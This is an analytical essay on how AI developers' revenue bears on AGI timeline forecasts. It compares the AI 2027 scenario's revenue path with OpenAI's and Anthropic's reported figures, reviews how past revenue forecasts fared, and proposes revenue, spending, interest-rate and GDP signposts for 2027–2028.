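Anthropic's revenue in 2027 probably matters little for the computing power it has that year, but a good deal for what it has in 2029. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. These partners and their lenders have to pay for new data centres before Anthropic pays them. If they began to doubt that Anthropic could meet its later commitments, they could build less or try to rent the chips to someone else.

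### Counting revenue twice

A forecaster who treats revenue as both a measure and a cause of AI progress can react twice to the same news. For example, revenue growth might slow from sixfold to threefold a year when the hypothetical $1 trillion threshold is 23 points and 18 months away.

| How the forecaster uses the slowdown | Time to the milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 18 months | – |
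| As a cause only | 21 months | 3 months |
| As a measure only | 30 months | 12 months |
| As both | 38 months | 20 months |

The second row assumes that existing contracts keep computing capacity growing 3× a year for one more year, that it then grows 1.5× a year, and that growth in computing accounts for half of progress. The delay is short because the milestone is close. The same slowdown would cause a delay of about 17 months for a milestone 60 points away, which would take four years at the current pace. Whether developers earn enough to fund their budgets therefore matters little to someone with short timelines but a lot to someone with long ones. Both estimates are on the low side because software research also needs computing power for experiments.

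Whether the 20-month delay is right depends on why sales slowed. If customers found better models less useful than they had hoped, both adjustments are fair, because each point of ability is worth less and the developer has less to spend. If the developer ran out of chips to serve customers, the slowdown isn't new evidence about ability, and only the shortage should change the forecast.

About half of Anthropic's growth in 2026 came from additional computing capacity. A forecaster who attributes all the growth to better models and also raises the forecast for computing power counts that capacity twice.

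## Revenue paths in short-timeline and long-timeline forecasts, compared with the record

In 2024 and 2025, several people with firm views on AI timelines published revenue forecasts for particular dates, and enough time has passed to check them. Forecasters can't quietly adjust these published figures, as they can the inputs of a model.

### The path in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and two colleagues, gives the most detailed path. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the field and has AI that codes better than its best engineers by March 2027, AI that does better research than any human by August, and superintelligence by December. Lifland later explained that they set the scenario in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median year when they began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder had moved to early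 2028. They kept the date partly because changing it would have been a lot of work, and partly because 2027 still seemed about as justified, since each of them thought it was roughly the single most likely year.

The table compares OpenBrain's revenue run rate with that of the highest-earning real developer, in billions of dollars. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the scenario's figures for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives its figure for September 2026.

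| Date | OpenBrain in the scenario | Highest-earning developer |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 18 | about 20 (OpenAI) |
| September 2026 | 38 | 71 (Anthropic, est.) |
| End of 2026 | 55 | 81 by 31 October (Anthropic) |
| Mid-2027 | about 100 | – |
| October 2027 | 191 | – |

The scenario's summary box gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue for 2026, but its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives $45 billion. A run rate that climbed steadily from $18 billion to $55 billion would bring in about $33 billion over the year, so the $35 billion figure fits that path better.

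Dean started from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. He assumed that growth would slow only gradually, from 250% in 2025 to 211% in 2027, because customers would pay high prices for agents that could work like remote employees. His forecast for 2027 was therefore $140 billion in revenue, against computing costs of $100 billion.

FutureSearch, which helped with parts of the scenario, asked whether a developer could really earn enough to pay for all this. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) split the revenue by product, in billions of dollars a year:

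| Product | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | 3.8 | 14.5 | 3.8× |
| Assistants for office workers | 2.3 | 17.4 | 7.6× |
| Agents | 0.5 | 62.6 | 125× |
| Total | 6.6 | 94.5 | 14× |

FutureSearch's headline total was $99 billion. The missing $4.5 billion is probably API sales, which it didn't expect to drive growth.

Two thirds of the revenue had to come from products that barely existed. FutureSearch envisioned agents doing the work of personal assistants, customer service staff, analysts, programmers and researchers. According to reports at the time, low-end agents would cost $2,000 a month and software development agents $10,000. At those prices, $62.6 billion a year would pay for 2.6 million low-end agents or about 520,000 software development agents.

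FutureSearch did not think the scenario's $100 billion was likely. Its own median forecast for mid-2027 was $39 billion, including only $3.7 billion from agents, with an 80% interval of $11 billion to $70 billion. The $100 billion figure was an estimate of what a developer might earn if AI improved as fast as in the scenario.

### Reality ahead of the scenario

Anthropic reached the scenario's revenue levels early. If OpenBrain's run rate grows steadily from $55 billion at the end of 2026 to $100 billion at the end of June 2027, it passes $81 billion in late April 2027, almost six months after Anthropic did. Anthropic's lead over the scenario was nearly seven months at the end of July 2026 and about five and a half at the end of September, so the summer slowdown shortened the lead only a little.

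Anthropic can also match the scenario if its growth slows to 7.4% a month, about half of October's pace. That rate would take it from $81 billion to $191 billion in a year.

FutureSearch was right that agents would bring in most of the growth, but wrong about how customers would pay for them. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from the kind of metered sales that FutureSearch had set aside, and few customers pay a salary-like monthly fee for an agent. The payment method matters for timelines because a firm that pays $10,000 a month for an AI programmer has probably decided not to hire a person, while a firm that pays by the token may only be giving its programmers a better tool.

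Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder revenue forecast in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). The essay predicted AGI by 2027 and, before that, a $100 billion run rate from AI at one large company by mid-2026. In March 2026, a grader who used Claude to check the essay's claims called revenue its clearest miss and put the best company at $60 billion. A commenter replied that an error of less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially with months left before the forecast date. The $60 billion figure was doubtful, since Anthropic's run rate was only $30 billion in April.

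Aschenbrenner forecast a $100 billion run rate by mid-2026, but no developer reached it by then. At October's pace of growth, Anthropic would reach it in mid-December, about six months late. He was nearly right about the size of the market, but he could hardly have predicted that Anthropic would be the company, since its run rate was below $1 billion when he wrote.

### Developers' own projections

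OpenAI's revenue projections were much lower than the scenario's. In 2024 its internal documents showed revenue reaching $100 billion in 2029, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI’s Trillion Dollar Question*. By the spring of 2025 OpenAI had raised that projection to about $125 billion. In November 2025 Altman hinted that revenue could reach $100 billion in 2027, as Ma (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*.

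OpenAI raised its revenue forecast for the next five years by about 27% (Muppidi and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*). In February 2026, the company expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030 (Ghaffary 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). To go from $13 billion in 2025 to $280 billion in 2030, revenue would have to grow by a factor of 1.85 a year, far below the factor of three that Dean assumed.

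Anthropic's early projections now look even more cautious. Sceptics of short timelines used to cite its forecast of $34.5 billion in revenue for 2027, and one wrote that a world about to get AGI should look far scarier than that. Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

A company's revenue forecast is weak evidence of what its managers believe about AGI. Managers who raise money on a forecast have to defend it later, so they have reason to choose one they can beat. But they also want a high valuation, which gives them reason to forecast more revenue. OpenAI's more recent target of $70 billion for the end of 2026 now looks too high.

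Outside forecasters have revised their figures at least as sharply. FutureSearch's median forecast for OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 rose from $42 billion in June 2026 to $66 billion in late August, $92 billion in October and $95 billion in November, according to its *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026). The November figure is close to the $99 billion FutureSearch had calculated for the scenario eighteen months earlier, though it then thought revenue that high was very unlikely.

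The forecast in FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be* (2026) may already be out of date. It started from an estimated $63–68 billion at the end of 2026 and assumed growth of 20–25% a quarter, but OpenAI was reportedly still at about $50 billion at the end of November. The same growth from $50 billion would give $72–78 billion in mid-2027, near the bottom of FutureSearch's range of $64 billion to $145 billion.

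### The critics' case

*Comments on “AI 2027”*, which appeared online soon after the scenario, was the most thorough critique of its finances. The critic found revenue of $140 billion in 2027 implausible because OpenAI expected less than that in 2029. FutureSearch had also put ChatGPT's paid subscribers at 27 million in April 2025, when the true figure was 20 million. The critic thought FutureSearch had assumed that OpenAI would have a near-monopoly on agents, although OpenAI had no great technical lead and companies choose suppliers more carefully than consumers do.

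The critic's larger worry was funding. If one developer's research budget kept growing 2.6-fold a year from $4 billion in 2024, it would reach $183 billion in 2028, more than the $155 billion of venture capital that went into all enterprise software in 2024. The critic argued that investors want profits and OpenAI could not make any, so research spending would probably fall by a factor of ten or more in an "AI winter". Timelines would then depend on whether developers reached AGI just before the money ran out or just after. A superhuman coder that needed one more year of scaling than the scenario allowed might not arrive until the mid-2030s.

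Lifland replied that he did not expect anything so abrupt. If AGI were close in 2027, he said, revenue would be rising and investors would keep paying, even if more slowly. Romeo Dean agreed that $140 billion would be too high as an unconditional median for revenue, but thought it might be conservative for a world in which AI improved as fast as in the scenario. He added that OpenBrain stood for whichever developer earned the most, so OpenAI's plans were the wrong comparison.

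So far the critic has been mostly right about OpenAI and wrong about the industry. OpenAI lost its lead in sales to businesses, and in the second quarter of 2026 it made an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion. The critic also predicted that OpenAI would never again raise as much money as it just had, and said that its investor SoftBank was essentially out of funds. But in March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that SoftBank helped to lead. Dean's definition of OpenBrain matters a great deal because the developer that beat the scenario was Anthropic.

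### The pace-of-progress multiplier

The AI Futures Project turned comparisons like these into a single number. Its pace-of-progress multiplier measures how fast reality moves through the scenario:

pace = months the scenario took to reach a level ÷ months reality took to reach it

A pace of 1 means events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June. A rise that took two to three months in the scenario therefore took about six months in reality, a pace between a third and a half. The project itself calculated a pace of 0.44.

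Revenue did better. OpenAI's run rate was about $8 billion in March 2025 and $20 billion in December. A path from $8 billion to $18 billion over those nine months grows 9.4% a month and would have reached $20 billion about five weeks later. Actual revenue therefore covered about 10.2 months of the path in nine months, or 1.13 times the forecast pace. By the same method, Anthropic's $81 billion run rate at the end of October 2026 gives a pace of about 1.3.

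The multiplier also converts the scenario's dates into new ones:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) ÷ pace

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after April 2025, from December 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, and with that included, its model gave a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

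The 0.65 was the project's overall result in February 2026. The project averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58–66%. A plain average over all 15 predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. The forecasters averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate. This choice is defensible, but it moves the dates by months, so the second digit of 0.65 isn't very meaningful.

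The results varied widely by measure. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% in mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. METR's coding time horizon was on pace with one version of the forecasters' trajectory, but grew at 0.66 times the pace of the version they originally published, which contained an error.

AI's contribution to speeding up research was the furthest behind the forecast, at a pace of 0.17. This figure makes growth look slower than it was, because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The revision moved the whole estimated trend down but left its slope about the same, so the latest estimate was only slightly above the original starting point.

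Todd, writing in October 2026, cites the project's August update for a later pace of 70–90%. Valuations still remained well behind the scenario, in which OpenBrain is worth $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026, or about 45 times its run rate. OpenAI was raising money in November at $1.25 trillion, 25 times its run rate, and the top of Anthropic's planned price range valued it at less than 13 times its run rate. Investors expected very fast growth, but less than the scenario's investors did.

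### Three paths to 2030

The next table gives illustrative figures for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic under short, medium and long timelines. Figures are in billions of dollars at the end of each year, starting from about $150 billion at the end of 2026. The growth rates come from published forecasts, but matching them to particular timelines is a simplification.

| Timeline | Growth assumed | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
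|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (AGI by the end of 2028) | 4.5× a year, the scenario's pace in 2027 | 675 | 3,000 | Over 10,000, if developers sell it |
| Medium (AGI in the 2030s) | 2.6×, with growth shrinking by a fifth each year | 390 | 840 | 2,500 |
| Long (AGI after 2040) | 2×, then 1.5×, then 1.25× a year | 300 | 450 | 700 |

The long-timeline path follows the slowdown that You and Bye describe for an industry that matures normally. Even on this path, AI becomes one of the largest businesses in the world.

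OpenAI's February projection fits the long path best. On that path, the two companies take in about $630 billion during 2030. If OpenAI kept its 38% share of their October run rate, it would take in $240 billion, a little below the $280 billion it expects. The plan OpenAI has shown investors therefore doesn't require AGI soon, although the company talks about building it soon.

The last cell for short timelines is the least reliable in the table. A developer with superintelligence might sell very little of it, and in the scenario the US government takes a growing role in deciding what OpenBrain can do. Extending 4.5-fold growth to 2030 would give $60 trillion, which is too large to be a meaningful forecast.

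### Where the forecasts overlap and where they part

Early revenue is weak evidence about which path is right, because forecasters with very different timelines expected similar numbers at first. Erdil's long timeline depended on Nvidia's growth slowing gradually. If the first doubling took a year, his path put Nvidia's sales at roughly $310 billion a year in the spring of 2026, slightly below the actual figure. Neither his path nor the AI 2027 path was ruled out in its first year, and the next doubling on Erdil's path isn't due until the autumn of 2027.

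A rough calculation shows how much the developers' own revenue has revealed. FutureSearch's median path of May 2025 runs from $8 billion to $39 billion and passes through about $23 billion in September 2026. The scenario's figure was $38 billion. Both were too low. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the likelihood ratio in favour of the scenario's path is:

ratio = exp((*d*₁² − *d*₂²) ÷ 2)

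Here *d*₁ is the number of standard deviations by which FutureSearch's path missed, and *d*₂ is the same for the scenario's path. FutureSearch's 80% interval implies a standard deviation of about a factor of two. With that standard deviation, Anthropic's $71 billion was 1.6 standard deviations above the lower path and 0.9 above the higher one, which gives a ratio of 2.5.

With a standard deviation of a factor of three, which seems fairer for a new industry, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.4. FutureSearch was forecasting OpenAI's revenue, and using OpenAI's $50 billion with the original standard deviation gives 1.7. Someone who gave short timelines a 25% chance beforehand would end up between 32% and 45%. Even that overstates the evidence for short timelines, because it assumes all sceptics expected FutureSearch's path. A sceptic who had foreseen a boom in coding tools should barely change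 their estimate.

The next two years could be much more informative. In this invented example, a forecaster who has reached 33% compares AGI by the end of 2028 with AGI after 2040. The last two rows apply if revenue passed $400 billion in 2027.

| Combined run rate | Probability if timelines are short | Probability if timelines are long | Likelihood ratio | Belief in short timelines afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
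| End of 2027: at least $400 billion | 65% | 20% | 3.3 | 62% |
| End of 2027: less | 35% | 80% | 0.44 | 18% |
| End of 2028: at least $1.5 trillion | 60% | 10% | 6 | 91% |
| End of 2028: less | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 42% |

The forecaster gives revenue only a 65% chance of passing $400 billion under short timelines because several things could hold sales down just before AGI. Developers might run out of chips, governments might restrict releases, or companies might keep their best models for their own research. A forecaster who gave these limits a high enough probability could make any revenue figure compatible with short timelines, but could then no longer cite fast growth as evidence for them.

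### The revision of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI 2027 forecasters returned to dates close to their original ones. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

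They had moved a long way in the other direction first, while revenue was at or above the scenario's path:

| Date | Leader's revenue against the scenario | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | Early 2028 |
| February 2026 | Slightly ahead | 2029 |
| August 2026 | Far ahead | November 2027 |

The project's definition of the milestone changed a little over this period, but revenue wasn't driving its forecasts. The project lengthened its timelines in 2025 even though revenue slightly beat the scenario, and shortened them sharply in November 2026 even though revenue growth had slowed.

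What changed their minds in November was METR's estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic. The forecasters took it to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
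| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the August model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of these methods extrapolates revenue, but revenue indirectly influences the last one because the August model used it as one of its three anchors.

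The agreement among the dates counts for less because most of the methods rely on evidence about one company, much of it from that company's own staff. METR itself would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold. The earliest date in the table also moved later when the forecasters kept only simulations in which AI had sped up progress by 1.2-fold in May 2026. Outsiders can check Anthropic's revenue every quarter, unlike the speed of its research, which almost nobody outside the company can check.

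The revenue slowdown doesn't contradict the revision, though. OpenBrain's run rate grows about 10.5% a month in the first half of 2027, and Anthropic's grew 14% in October, so even the slower growth was faster than OpenBrain's. In the scenario, OpenBrain also withholds its best model in January 2027 and waits until July to release a cheaper relative of that model's successor. Dean expected the share of computing that serves customers to shrink as more went to automated research, so slower sales in a year of very fast research wouldn't surprise him.

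Revenue also lags research. If a better model takes about six months to affect published sales, the autumn's figures mostly reflect models Anthropic was developing in the spring, when the AI Futures Project thinks the speed-up was much smaller. A doubling of research speed between August and October should then begin to appear in revenue in the first half of 2027. If Anthropic is releasing its new models by then and sales growth is still falling, either METR's estimate was too high or the faster research isn't producing much that customers want.

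## Forecasting questions and proposed financial signposts

Revenue in 2027 can help settle a disagreement about timelines only if both sides write down beforehand what they expect. Several groups have forecast AI developers' revenue since late 2024, and most guessed too low.

### How forecasters have done

AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, opened its AI 2025 survey in late 2024, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI reports that most worked or studied in AI, many of them early in their careers, and that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined revenue run rate of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their forecasts were much more accurate on most of the benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they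 expected a best score of 40%, and the best model got 40.7%.

About half of the survey's underestimate of revenue came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as high. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. The median forecast implied 3.4× growth in a year from $4.7 billion, while revenue grew 4.75× from the true total, or 1.4 times as much. Multiplying 1.36 by 1.4 gives the full 1.9× error.

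Some respondents may also have confused annual with annualised revenue, but this probably mattered little. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used annualised revenue and two clearly used the full year's total. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, at first blamed this confusion for her forecast of $17 billion, which was very close to the companies' total revenue for 2025. She then realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading made no difference, as she wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

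Epoch AI suggests that if survey respondents this enthusiastic about AI underestimated its revenue, AI may be an even bigger deal than they thought. But respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey overall as those who expected them later. A revenue boom that neither group foresaw is evidence for short timelines only if short timelines made the boom more likely, and the survey gives little reason to think they did.

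For December 2026, Cotra forecast a combined run rate of $110 billion for the same three companies, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $110 billion by the end of September. Cotra called her forecast a roughly fivefold increase, but growth from $30.5 billion to $110 billion is only 3.6-fold. Fivefold growth would have given about $152 billion, which is close to what the combined run rate may be at the end of the year if Anthropic keeps growing at October's pace and OpenAI stays flat. Cotra also thought "nothing too crazy" would most likely happen in 2026, and gave AI a 10% chance of taking over nearly all AI research at the leading developer, so her forecasts imply that revenue could more than triple in an ordinary year.

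The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Todd, who sits on the panel, reports that its superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. The companies passed that by July. The panel also underestimated AI ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by 2030. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

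Todd's median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he concedes it may be too high. If he meant OpenAI and Anthropic alone, their revenue would have to grow 31% a month in November and December to reach that figure.

| Forecaster | Companies | Date forecast | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
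| Cotra | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | December 2026 | $110 billion | Passed by September |
| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI, Anthropic | End of 2026 | $90 billion | Passed by July |
| Todd | Frontier developers | End of 2026 | $225 billion | About $131 billion in October for OpenAI and Anthropic |

The low forecasts for both years assumed that revenue would grow about 3× or a little more. That was a reasonable inference from 2024, but it was wrong in both years. Todd's number is a reason not to overcorrect for those misses.

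### Prediction sites

By the end of October 2025, 141 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B in 2027?* (2025), giving it a 54% chance. That now looks too low. Anthropic's run rate should pass $100 billion in December 2026 if it keeps growing at October's pace, and if sales then stayed flat, its 2027 revenue would be $100 billion. The question may be hard to resolve, though. Google doesn't publish what its models earn, so DeepMind's revenue would be guesswork. Metaculus also plans to resolve the question on 3 January 2028, weeks before Anthropic could report its full-year revenue.

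By early 2025, only seven people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024), its version of the AI 2025 survey question. Their median was $15.7 billion, almost the same as the 421 survey respondents' forecast. The larger group was no more accurate, probably because both groups were extending the same recent trend. Metaculus later showed an estimate of $29.8 billion from 13 forecasters, but by then they could see the revenue coming in.

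By March 2026, 14 traders had joined the play-money Manifold market *Will Anthropic’s revenue run rate overtake OpenAI’s in 2026* (2026), which stood at 45%. Epoch AI had extended the two companies' growth trends, 10× a year for Anthropic and 3.4× for OpenAI, and projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. Anthropic was well ahead by August.

### The proposed signposts

The proposed signposts of $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion in annual revenue come from Thomas Larsen's range for the leading developer's revenue when AGI arrives. Anthropic is about to pass $100 billion, which will be little evidence of AGI. Revenue of $1 trillion would be ambiguous evidence, and $10 trillion by 2029 would be strong evidence.

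You and Bye compare AI revenue growth with world economic growth, a measure that depends less on round numbers. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep tripling their revenue every year, in less than four years they will be adding as much revenue annually as the world economy adds output. On that path, they would add about $1.9 trillion in the year to August 2029 and $5.7 trillion in the following year. A $111 trillion economy growing 5% a year, before adjusting for inflation, adds about $5.6 trillion.

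In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a possible sign that the Automated Coder is near: AI coding revenue looking likely to soon pass the combined pay of software engineers. Revenue passing that level would be strong evidence, since customers would be spending more on AI programmers than on human ones. If it didn't, that would be only weak evidence against the Automated Coder being near, because competition could keep AI coding cheap.

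The threshold is also vague. The worldwide estimate is $1.5 trillion, but counting only American engineers, roughly 1.5 million people earning $150,000 each, gives $225 billion. Revenue is also hard to track, because Anthropic last gave a figure for Claude Code in February 2026 and nobody publishes what other companies' coding tools spend on models. Regular figures for coding revenue would still be useful, because they would help show whether AI is earning money outside programming. If total revenue kept growing fast while coding's share shrank, that would be evidence against the theory that AI is only a very good programming tool.

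Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 extrapolation had **AI reaching a fifth of US GDP** in 2029. This milestone describes transformative AI well but makes a poor forecasting question, because no statistical agency measures AI's share of GDP. Forecasters have to infer it from developers' revenue with a multiplier that nobody has measured.

GDP growth is a better thing to ask about. On Greenblatt's path, most of the gain would come at the end, with the economy growing about 10% in the last year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected growth of about 2.5% a year, against a typical official or private forecast of 2.0%, so growth anywhere near 10% would surprise these median respondents. But it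 would come very late, perhaps years after AGI if firms were slow to reorganise.

In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems were capable of generating about $100 billion in total profits for its early investors. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on this definition. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would instead have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI.

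The profit test was a way to divide money and would have been a poor measure of AI progress. Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet each earn around $100 billion in profit a year without AGI. Profit also falls when a developer spends more on research, so a company that thought it was close to AGI might report its largest losses just beforehand. The expert panel avoids these problems, but experts still disagree about what AGI is.

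**A rise in long-term interest rates.** The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, that bond markets already contain a forecast. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. So do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Either belief, if enough investors held it, would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Low long-term rates therefore imply that investors don't expect transformative AI before the bonds mature. The standard formula is:

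real interest rate ≈ *ρ* + *γ* × *g*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience plus the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is about 3%. If investors think there is a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% a year in five years, the rate on a ten-year bond rises to about 3.8%. At a 25% chance, it rises to about 5%.

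A rise in real interest rates from 3% to 5% would be easy to see, but its cause would be hard to identify. Government deficits raise real rates too, and so does heavy borrowing to build data centres, which would happen in a boom even if no lender expected AGI. Treating the rise as evidence about AI timelines also assumes that bond investors have thought about AI and judged it well. A sharp rise would be a useful sign that wealthy, well-informed people had changed their minds about AI, but it would not be direct evidence about the models.

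### Writing a revenue question that can be answered

Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* includes the prediction that OpenBrain will have $45 billion in revenue in 2026. Its wording at first left room for doubt about whether this meant the run rate or the total for the calendar year, and the answer can depend on which:

| Company standing in for OpenBrain | Run rate by late 2026 | Revenue for calendar 2026 |
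|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $50 billion: yes | About $35 billion: no |
| Anthropic | $81 billion: yes | About $53 billion: yes |

OpenAI passes on one definition and misses by more than a fifth on the other. The market's creator later settled on the calendar-year total.

Traders on Manifold's *OpenAI reaches $100B revenue in 2028?* have also argued over whether to count annualised or full-year revenue. The market's creator at first thought annualised revenue was cleaner, while one trader preferred the full-year total because it is less noisy and easier to check. The creator then proposed counting total revenue over any 12 months, and worried that OpenAI could reach the target by selling below cost and then collapse. If OpenAI's run rate grew steadily from $50 billion at the end of 2026, growth of 2.9% a month would bring it to $100 billion by the end of 2028, but revenue for that year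 would be only about $85 billion. For the year's total to reach $100 billion, the run rate would have to end the year at about $125 billion. If it ended between $100 billion and $125 billion, the question would resolve YES on annualised revenue and NO on the full-year total.

The source of the figures needs as much care as the definition. A Manifold user called Bayesian wrote unusually detailed rules for a market on OpenAI's highest annualised revenue. Before OpenAI lists its shares, a single credible press report is enough for a yes unless other reliable sources contradict it. Afterwards, the market uses quarterly revenue multiplied by four. Under the first rule, a $60 billion threshold could have resolved to yes on the mistaken $70 billion report of September 2026 before another newspaper contradicted it nine days later. The second rule is much safer but slower. It gives $40 billion for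 OpenAI's third quarter, when the run rate was already about $50 billion.

A question should also use the companies' combined revenue, so that customers moving between rivals don't affect the answer. It should state whether sales through cloud partners are counted gross or net.

Finally, the threshold has to fall where people with different timelines expect different answers. The next table converts the previous section's three illustrative paths to 2030 into combined quarterly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, in billions of dollars. Their combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $27 billion.

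| Quarter | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2027 | 66 | 54 | 49 |
| Q4 2027 | 141 | 87 | 69 |
| Q4 2028 | 630 | 190 | 107 |

A threshold of $110 billion at the end of 2027 separates the short path from the other two fairly well. A threshold in the second quarter of 2027 would not be much use, because one good or bad month could move the total from one path to another.

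### Signposts for 2027 and 2028

Each revenue threshold below lies roughly halfway, in proportional terms, between neighbouring paths. The thresholds use recognised revenue, from Anthropic's quarterly filings and from OpenAI's filings or on-the-record statements by its finance chief. The spending question depends on Anthropic again publishing its share of Fortune 500 customers' expenses, which it first reported as under 0.1%.

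Forecasters should also decide now how to handle pauses in model releases. A longer and wider pause than Anthropic's could make every revenue question resolve no even as models kept improving. The simplest rule is to cancel a question if either company withholds its best model from ordinary customers for more than six months.

| Signpost | A yes would suggest | A no would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic together book at least $110 billion in Q4 2027 | Revenue has roughly tripled again, which favours AGI before 2030 unless coding tools explain most of it | AGI by the end of 2028 is less likely, with little bearing on the 2030s |
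| They book at least $140 billion in Q4 2028 | AI is outgrowing an ordinary maturing industry | The long path is about right, and AI is becoming a large but normal business |
| They book at least $350 billion in Q4 2028 | Customers are paying for far more than programming help, and AGI is probably close or already here | AGI has probably not been on general sale during 2028 |
| Anthropic's Fortune 500 customers spend at least 1% of their expenses on its products in any quarter by the end of 2028 | Large firms are handing over a noticeable share of their work | AI is still mostly a tool for existing staff, or has become very cheap |
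| US GDP grows at least 5% after inflation in 2028, with no recession in 2027 | Transformative AI may have begun | Almost nothing about AGI, because GDP would respond late |
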